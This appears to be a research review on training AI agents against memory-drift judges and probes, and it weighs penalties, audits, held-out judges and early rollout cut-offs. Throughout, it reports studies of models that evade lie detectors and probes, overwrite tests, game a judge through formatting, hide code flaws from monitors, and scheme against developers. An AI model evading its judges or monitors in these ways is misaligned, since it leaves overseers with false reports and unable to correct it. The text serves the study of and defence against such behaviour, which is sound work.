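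The main experiment was easier than penalising drift in that a simulated expert reviewed every flagged answer, so a true answer flagged by mistake kept its full value. Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant without the expert, in which false flags reduced the reward. The policies were still mostly honest when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies. But lying increased again when the detector's cut-off was low enough to catch more than 90%, because false flags had become common. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false flags help the policy learn what the detector reacts to and avoid it. The result is preliminary, and much of the increase came from one policy with an unusually high lying rate.

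### Rewarding corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, report a more favourable case, in which they rewarded Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, for correcting flagged claims in its own answers. One set of probes flags claims in a long answer that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and another set of probes scores the result. Both sets were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims and corrections using web search.

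The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, according to Gemini. The correction procedure accounted for 48 of those 58 points. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it contributed 35, partly because the model became more cautious after seeing them, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The other 10 points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims before correction.

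Those 10 points are the part most relevant to a drift penalty, and they don't seem to come from the policy avoiding claims. The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original model's 63.6. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could not lower its scores by changing its internal states. They conclude that in this case it was easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probes, but say this might change with more training. A frozen copy isn't sufficient protection, since Cundy and Gleave also used one and many of their policies evaded the detector. The direct reward for correcting a claim probably helped as well, because it reinforced a useful response to a flag, whereas a penalty only lowers the reward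 when a flag occurs.

Gemini both labelled the training data for the probes and graded the final answers. If it wrongly accepted some kind of claim, the probes could have learned the same error and the evaluation would not have revealed it. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### What carries over to memory drift

None of these experiments trained an agent that keeps notes over hundreds of steps. In the studies by Wong and colleagues and by Cundy and Gleave, the model gives a single reply, and the judge or probe can examine all of it. A drift judge has to compare a note with something the agent read hundreds of steps earlier, and the error may be in a file the judge is never given.

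The incentives also differ in a way that favours a drift penalty. Both studies rewarded the misbehaviour, giving 3 points for overwriting the tests and a higher reward for an undetected lie than for the truth. The killifish agent gains nothing from recording a wrong lifespan in a note, and an accurate one may help it answer correctly.

A drift judge can also be given the source article. The judge that checked the biographies saw the question and the biography but not the Wikipedia article, so it had to rely on what it already knew. The failure of the simple judge penalty on biographies is therefore weak evidence about a judge that can look up the figure.

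However, labels for drift are much less reliable than labels for cheating in the coding task, where a program could determine whether an answer was cheating. That check is how the researchers knew their judge was failing. The two judges in Fan and colleagues' test, by contrast, often disagreed about what counted as drift. Noisy labels make false flags more likely, and in one of the coding runs the policy learned to evade the probe from false flags alone. Noisy labels also make evasion harder to discover, because counting the drift that the judge missed requires a better way to identify it.

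Drift may also be common from the start, whereas the coding model had to discover its loophole. In the four-strategy example, the judge flagged 35% of rollouts before training and the agent succeeded in 70%. If each flag deducts half a point, the average penalty is 0.175 and the average reward for success is 0.70, so the penalty's dominance, the ratio of the two, is about 0.25. The dominance of the judge penalties in the coding experiments never exceeded about 0.15. Even a modest drift penalty could therefore affect early training more than those penalties did. That should make it more effective at changing behaviour, but it also increases the pressure to satisfy the judge.

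Studies that train agents to keep notes are closer to the subject, but they don't test for evasion. In the *TRUSTMEM* experiments, the version that used the verifier's score as a plain reward improved at first and then became unstable, with a sharp drop in both task reward and total reward. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the reward. Evasion could also explain it, because a policy learning to raise the verifier's score might get worse at the task. The drop in total reward doesn't rule this out, since the verifier's score had a weight of only 0.1 and could have risen while the total fell.

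Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, avoided asking a judge whether the notes looked faulty. They trained a model to write notes on long conversations and then tested what the notes were good for. One fixed model answers questions using only what it can retrieve from the notes, and another compares the answers with a reference. Outdated or distorted values earn no credit. Some questions are traps about things that should not have been stored, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The reward for the notes on each piece of conversation is

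$$s = \text{recall} + 2 \times \text{later use} - 0.3 \times \text{growth}$$

where recall covers facts from that piece (including the traps), later use covers questions that combine it with other pieces, and growth is a penalty from 0 to 1 for storing too much text. An agent that wrote nothing would avoid the growth penalty but fail almost all the questions. If the killifish note gave the lifespan in years, the answer would be wrong however well the note was written.

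The resulting model averaged 55.5% across four memory systems, compared with 47.7% for the starting model and 54.6% for the much larger Claude Opus 5. On one of the four systems, which wasn't used in training, it beat Claude Opus 5 by nearly three points. The gain over the starting model also includes the effect of an earlier training stage, in which the model learned from a stronger one. Fei and colleagues didn't test the parts of the reward separately or repeat the training with other seeds, so it is unclear how much the traps or the growth penalty contributed.

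## Lowering the risk, and the case for not penalising at all

### Asking about planted facts

Fei and colleagues tested notes by having a model answer questions using them. A developer can test for drift similarly by planting a fact early in a task, such as a lifespan of four to six months. The developer asks for the fact 300 steps later, when the agent can no longer open the article. A program compares the answer with the planted value, so no judge has to decide whether a note looks faulty.

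A few randomly chosen questions will miss most errors. Suppose an agent records 50 facts, gets four wrong, and is then asked about five chosen at random. There is about a 35% chance that at least one question hits an error. That would be a poor true-positive rate for a judge, but an agent that can't predict the questions can't learn to drift in ways they miss.

The measured decline in memory also depends on the type of question. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory systems on the same personal facts at up to eight points in a growing history of conversations. One model, Qwen3.5-35B, kept the whole history in its context. Its accuracy on questions about the current state of a fact fell from 68.8% at the first two points to 32.7% at the last two, while its accuracy on questions about how a fact had changed fell from 49.0% to 6.7%. A developer who asked only for current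 values would have missed the larger drop.

An agent can answer wrongly even when its notes are good. When the systems failed, a simple search could find the evidence about ten times as often as it couldn't. Rewarding the agent's own answers would therefore penalise many good notes that it failed to use, which is a reason to use a separate, fixed model to answer from the notes, as Fei and colleagues did.

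Some planted facts should change during the task, because otherwise an agent that never changed a note would do well. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding, 2026) describes 56 test episodes that vary whether an agent should update a memory, keep it or treat it as uncertain. Some episodes give the agent misinformation. Memory systems with similar overall scores behaved quite differently.

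Another option is to use a rule to compare notes with the logged observations. In *All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), every note carries a pointer to the passage it came from, so a program can work out how much of the evidence needed for the answer a new note covers. This rule checks where a note points, but not whether it reports the passage correctly, so a note that cited the killifish article and gave the lifespan in years would pass. The researchers also wanted to score the meaning of each action, so they trained a reward model first on the rule's scores and then to prefer a reasoning model's scores over the rule's. The resulting agent scored 61.0 on a benchmark of long conversations, against 58.7 for the best rival, but its reward again came from a judge.

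Planted facts and rules mainly catch semantic drift in facts that have a definite value. They won't catch a lesson that has become too vague, or a bad habit in the agent's methods, unless a later question depends on it. The agent can also game them. If planted facts look out of place, it may learn to recognise them and store only those with care. It could also copy whole articles into its notes. *Mem-α* (2025) discourages copying with a reward of

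$$1 - \frac{l_m}{l_c}$$

where l_m is the length of the memory and l_c the length of the source text. For the eight ageing articles, about 328,000 tokens in all, copying everything earns 0 and notes of 3,000 tokens earn 0.99. Doubling the notes to 6,000 tokens still earns 0.98, so the term prevents wholesale copying and has little other effect.

### Measuring with something the reward doesn't use

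A developer who does use a judge in training can measure the result by other means. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, although they built a benchmark rather than training an agent. They studied agents that let irrelevant personal memories affect how they use software tools. For example, an agent chooses a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue because it remembers that its user skims novels. This isn't memory drift in the sense used here, because the memory is accurate and the agent misapplies it.

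Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and judged how strongly GPT-5.2 drifted in each. It used its score and explanation to write the next version of the scenario, for up to four attempts, and the researchers kept the attempt with the highest score. The judge's scores only guided this search, and a rule-based program produced the results by counting how many critical settings had flipped to a worse value. In the eight models tested, 38% to 83% of these settings flipped with the biased memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

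If the judge had also supplied the results, picking its highest-scoring attempts would have selected for its errors. The program's count avoids that problem, but Dabas and colleagues describe the scenarios as worst cases. For memory drift, a judge could similarly set the penalty while a program measures the published drift rate by extracting each figure from the notes and comparing it with the article. This is harder for notes than for tool settings, which have a fixed list of possible values.

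Even a crude check can expose a large failure. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small model trained with GRPO to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had found a style of formatting that led the judge to mark its answers correct. Searching for the reference answer will miss some correct paraphrases, but they could hardly explain a gap this wide.

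Where no program can do the checking, a developer can use judges that had no part in the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its policies with a panel of three leading models from different families. A panel depends less on any one model's quirks, but its members can share weaknesses, as the held-out judges did in the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues. People can therefore compare a random sample of rollouts, including some that the judge passed, with the sources.

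### When to stop a run

An obvious rule is to stop when flags keep falling but audited drift doesn't. The earlier simulation of 1,000 updates shows how well the rule would work. The last column gives the judge's true-positive rate, which auditors can estimate by checking both flagged and unflagged rollouts.

| Updates | Flag rate | Rollouts with drift | Share of drift the judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
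| 0 | 33% | 38% | 79% |
| 200 | 24% | 30% | 70% |
| 400 | 10% | 23% | 28% |
| 600 | 7% | 28% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 37% | 10% |

Drift starts rising again between updates 400 and 600. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 23% to 28%, auditors would need to check about 1,200 random rollouts each time. The judge's true-positive rate gives an earlier and clearer warning. It has fallen sharply by update 400, when drift is near its lowest, and checking 200 flagged and 200 unflagged rollouts is enough to distinguish a rate of 70% from one of 28%.

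A better rule is therefore to pause when the judge's true-positive rate drops sharply, even if drift is still falling. The drop may be due to evasion, or repair might have removed the most obvious drift first and left the cases that any judge would find difficult. The auditors can tell which it is by looking at the drift the judge missed. If they find a new way of writing that hides drift, the developer can go back to the checkpoint where audits found the least drift. This assumes that the auditors recognise drift reliably, but the annotators in Fan and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed about it.

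### Testing and improving the judge

Audits take time, so it helps to have a cheaper warning that runs at every checkpoint. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite a model's output and see how the judge's score changes. Five versions change the formatting and keep the meaning, and five reword the content and keep the formatting. If Δ_fmt and Δ_cnt are the average drops in score, the test statistic is

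$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. A value near 1 means that the score depends mostly on formatting, which suggests that the policy is exploiting the judge.

The complete system also tracks how well the judge agrees with people. On 1,200 human-labelled outputs, it found 78.6% of the gaming, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. Its warnings came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality. It needed only about 25 minutes of human checking per run of ten checkpoints. When the researchers adapted outputs to evade the test, the share of correct alarms fell to 65.9%.

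Rewording a note shows whether a drift judge is sensitive to phrasing, but not whether it detects a false figure. The developer should therefore also change "months" to "years" in notes the judge has passed and check that it now flags them. If the judge stops flagging them as training goes on, the policy has found a way of writing that hides errors. This test covers only the kinds of error the developer thinks to insert.

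A judge's instructions can also be improved using cases where the true outcome is known. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) kept a small judge model fixed and had a program repeatedly rewrite its marking guide, or rubric, so that its verdicts would match real outcomes, such as whether an agent had changed a customer's booking. They then froze the rubric and tested it on new tasks. The rate at which the judge passed failed attempts fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5%.

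That result is weak evidence, because the whole difference comes from three attempts and the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The idea still suits memory drift, since planted facts and human audits can supply the true outcomes. Quinn and colleagues intended the rubric for measurement and didn't train a policy against it. It would be under the same optimisation pressure as any other judge if it were used as a reward.

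### Cutting a rollout short

Training doesn't have to give a drifting rollout a lower reward. Screening leaves the whole rollout out, which wastes the good work done before the drift began. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, keep the good part. They study agents that ask questions to find a hidden answer, and define belief deviation as a growing gap between what the agent believes and the true state of the problem. They measure it by

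$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true answer. At a probability of one-half, Ψ is 0.69, and at one in a hundred it is 4.6.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose Ψ gets high enough stops making progress on average. The useless steps that follow also distort training by reducing the credit given to earlier, useful questions. If the useless stretch is long enough compared with the useful one, training discourages the useful questions as well.

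Their method, T³, works as follows:

1. During a rollout, keep track of which answers are still consistent with what the agent has learned, or use a simpler sign of progress.
2. At each turn, check whether the agent has narrowed the possibilities by more than a set minimum.
3. If it hasn't done so for k turns in a row, end the rollout.
4. Train on the part before the cut with an ordinary algorithm such as GRPO.

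The table shows the sign they used for each task and the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

| Task | When the rollout ends | GRPO | GRPO with T³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a hidden number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 61.3 | 91.4 |
| Identify hidden circuits | Three turns rule out no candidates | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Explain a strange story | A judge model answers "unknown" five times in a row | 36.5 | 39.5 |
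| Estimate a user's taste in films | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Recommend a film | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 12.0 | 32.7 |

With another algorithm, the film recommendation score rose from 14.7 to 55.7. T³ also cut the tokens generated in training by up to 34%.

The number-guessing task is the closest to memory drift, because a guess that contradicts earlier feedback shows that the agent has lost track of something it was told. It also had one of the largest gains. But part of the benefit may come from shorter rollouts. On the circuit task with PPO, ending rollouts at random with a 10% chance per step raised accuracy from 61.7% to 69.0%, about as much as ending them after two turns without progress (69.2%). Waiting for four turns raised it further, to 79.3%. With a 50% chance of ending at each step, accuracy fell to 13.2%.

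In the killifish task, a developer could end the rollout at step 350, when the wrong figure first appears, and train only on what came before. The agent would still have some incentive to avoid detection, since a rollout that ends early presumably can't earn the reward for a right answer. Zou and colleagues mostly used signs that are hard to fake, such as a contradiction that a program can check, whereas a language model that judged each note would be easier to fool. They compared T³ with ordinary training and not with a penalty, so it isn't known whether T³ or a penalty leads to less evasion.

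A flag could also be used to create a better example for the agent to learn from. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that favours cautious use of monitors in training, lists several such options. In one, the model sees the judge's findings after a rollout and writes down what it should have done. A copy of the model then uses this advice to produce better outputs, which the original model learns from. The agent would then see an accurate killifish note instead of only losing reward for a bad one. The essay presents this as an untested idea to study.

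### Retraining the judge on its misses

When auditors find drifted notes that the judge passed, the developer can add them to the judge's training examples and continue. This should improve detection of the forms of drift the policy has already used, but the policy may move on to others, as one did when Lyu and colleagues blocked a single pattern. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the actual loophole, and the policy still learned to lower the probe's scores, except in repeats of the runs that had supplied the probe's examples. They consider such repeats too expensive for most real training.

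The cycle of evasion and retraining can end without a perfect judge. In the four-strategy example, with half a point off per flag, repair earns as much as evasion once the judge flags 30% of evasive drift. Retraining therefore works if the judge flags more than 30% of every form of evasion the policy can easily find. If the judge still flags less than 30% of one common form, the policy can settle on that form.

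Once developers have used a missed case to retrain the judge, they can no longer use that case as an independent test of it, so they should keep some audited rollouts out of its training data.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who supervised the work by Wong and colleagues, raises another concern about probes. If a developer retrains the probe every 100 steps or so, the model may learn internal states that no simple probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards to inspect the finished model. Nanda adds that regular retraining would probably make the method more effective, so a developer would have to choose between a more effective method and a model that probes can still read. With a text judge, the corresponding risk is that the agent learns to write notes that no reader can easily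 check.

### Using the judge only to measure

Some people would keep the judge out of training altogether. Matt MacDermott gives the clearest argument for this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), which is about AI systems with the wrong goals. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training methods produce a well-behaved model, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer penalises failing the test, and the test is easy to get around, bad models mostly learn to pass it, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test and discards every model that fails, the chance is

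$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

For memory drift, a developer would train agents with different instructions for summaries or different memory designs, and use the judge only to reject the ones that drift.

The method requires extra training. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six full runs on average. MacDermott acknowledges that the method achieves little if good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, the chance that a passing model is good is just 2%. A commenter adds that the training methods may all succeed or fail together, so trying another might not help.

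In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz states a stricter rule, that developers should train on a model's final output and never on how it got there or on the technique they use to inspect it. He argues that training against that technique teaches the model to defeat it. The rule would forbid penalising notes that an agent writes only for itself, because they are part of its method, but not notes written for a user, which are part of the output.

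Industry groups have adopted a milder version of this position for written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer not to train the reasoning to "look nice". Google gives a similar reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

### Penalising with safeguards

Nanda rejects a blanket ban on penalising flagged behaviours, arguing that all training puts pressure on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that experiments should settle whether a particular kind of pressure causes trouble. Nanda also argues that if the model has an honest way to do well, the detector doesn't have to be unbeatable, only harder to beat than the honest way is to learn. The comparison between repair and evasion illustrates this point with numbers.

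*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation, with the measures chosen to fail in different ways. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code from monitors. The model could use its reasoning to do better against either a monitor that read only its code or one that also read its reasoning. When it faced both at once, it could no longer do so without alerting the monitor that read its reasoning. For memory drift, this suggests combining a judge that reads the agent's notes with a program that checks its answers.

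Wong and colleagues also take this view. They recommend stronger judges, easier tasks and a low cut-off that catches most faults but raises many false flags. The low cut-off may not suit memory drift. In the four-strategy example, repair can beat the other strategies only if the judge flags evasive drift more often than clean work, so a lower cut-off helps only if it adds more correct flags on evasive notes than false flags on good ones. False flags also encourage an agent to stop taking notes. Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring is no substitute for careful task design.

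### Making drift cost success

Developers can also change the task so that bad notes lead to failure. *Learning to Remember* (2026) does this by scoring each session of note-taking on the questions that the agent answers later:

$$R_{\text{mem}} = 0.5\,r_{\text{tool}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

Here r_j is the score on question j, M is the number of questions, and r_tool rewards valid use of the memory tools. With ten questions, a wrong killifish lifespan that spoils one answer lowers the reward by 0.1.

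This partly answers Han and colleagues' objection that rewarding a right answer can't distinguish good notes from bad ones that happen to be sufficient. Two sets of notes that both contain the answer to one question will often differ in which of the other nine they cover. Facts that aren't needed for any question still don't affect the reward, and writing good questions for every task takes work.

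Other researchers change the memory system itself. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) let an agent keep working from its full context while another process writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary preserves the plan and the facts that the agent used in its next few steps, and the system corrects the summary before the agent switches to it. In one run without this check, an agent had three candidate names, but the summary dropped the right one, Tom, and the agent never returned to it.

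Omissions like this caused about 90% of the summary failures in their tests. They don't contradict the source, so a judge that looks only for contradictions would miss them. Slipstream raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points and reduced running time by up to 39.7%. However, it checks only two to four steps ahead on average, so it wouldn't catch the omission of a lifespan that the agent reads at step 20 and doesn't need until step 350.

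*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system that checks memories by probing the environment they describe. The system improved task reward and lowered costs with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under this system, the killifish agent would reopen the article before saving the figure. Neither this system nor Slipstream ties reward to a judge's verdict, so neither gives the agent a reason to write notes that merely look accurate.

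### Where the positions part

People who would keep the judge out of training think a measure that hasn't been trained against is hard to replace. Replying to Nanda, the researcher Bronson Schoen argues that a held-out detector is crucial. A developer who trains against a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and after that its internal states. If the developer trains against the internal states too, nothing is left to check. Nanda answers that developers can inspect a model's internals in many ways, and that defeating one method needn't defeat the rest.

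Memory drift is an easier case than hidden motives because training against the judge doesn't change the articles or the log of observations, so someone can always compare the agent's memory with them. Keeping a judge out of training therefore matters less for figures and names than for vague lessons and changed priorities, which have no simple record to compare with.

The cost of leaving drift alone is a separate dispute. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* offers a way to think about it, using models that scheme against their developers. Suppose that, without a penalty, training gives a good model with probability A, a detectably bad one with probability W, and an undetectably bad one with probability S. If the penalty removes only the detectable cases, both of the others become more likely. Let R be the factor by which the penalty also improves the odds of a good model over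 an undetectably bad one. Undetectable cases avoid becoming more common only if

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{W}{A}$$

With invented starting values of 50% for accurate notes, 40% for visible drift and 10% for hidden drift, R has to be at least 1.8 to keep hidden drift from rising. At R = 1, hidden drift rises to 17% and accurate notes rise to 83%. That could be a terrible trade for a scheming model, but many developers would accept it for an agent that sometimes gets a lifespan wrong. One commenter on the essay similarly argues that when a fault is common but does little harm each time, there is little use in seeing it again and again, and good reason to train it away.

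A judge kept out of training can still reduce drift in the agent's work. It can run while the agent is in use, and a flag can make the agent reopen the article before it continues. This takes extra computation on every job and helps only with the drift that the judge catches, but it doesn't teach the policy to tailor its writing to the judge.

The deepest disagreement is over whether developers would notice evasion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises the view of the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objects even to training against bad outputs because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. A commenter on Nanda's essay suspects that reinforcement learning teaches models to escape many detectors at once. Held-out judges lost accuracy in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, which gives that suspicion some support.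 But their program for checking the tests did expose the cheating, and checking notes against articles could expose many kinds of drift.

Schoen also worries about the burden of proof, and expects companies to assume that a method doesn't cause concealment, and to use it if it helps, unless someone has already shown that it does. A commenter on the essay about scheming monitors similarly says that an organisation has an incentive to announce success once its most obvious measure looks good. A developer can reduce that temptation by committing to an audit schedule and a stopping rule before training starts.
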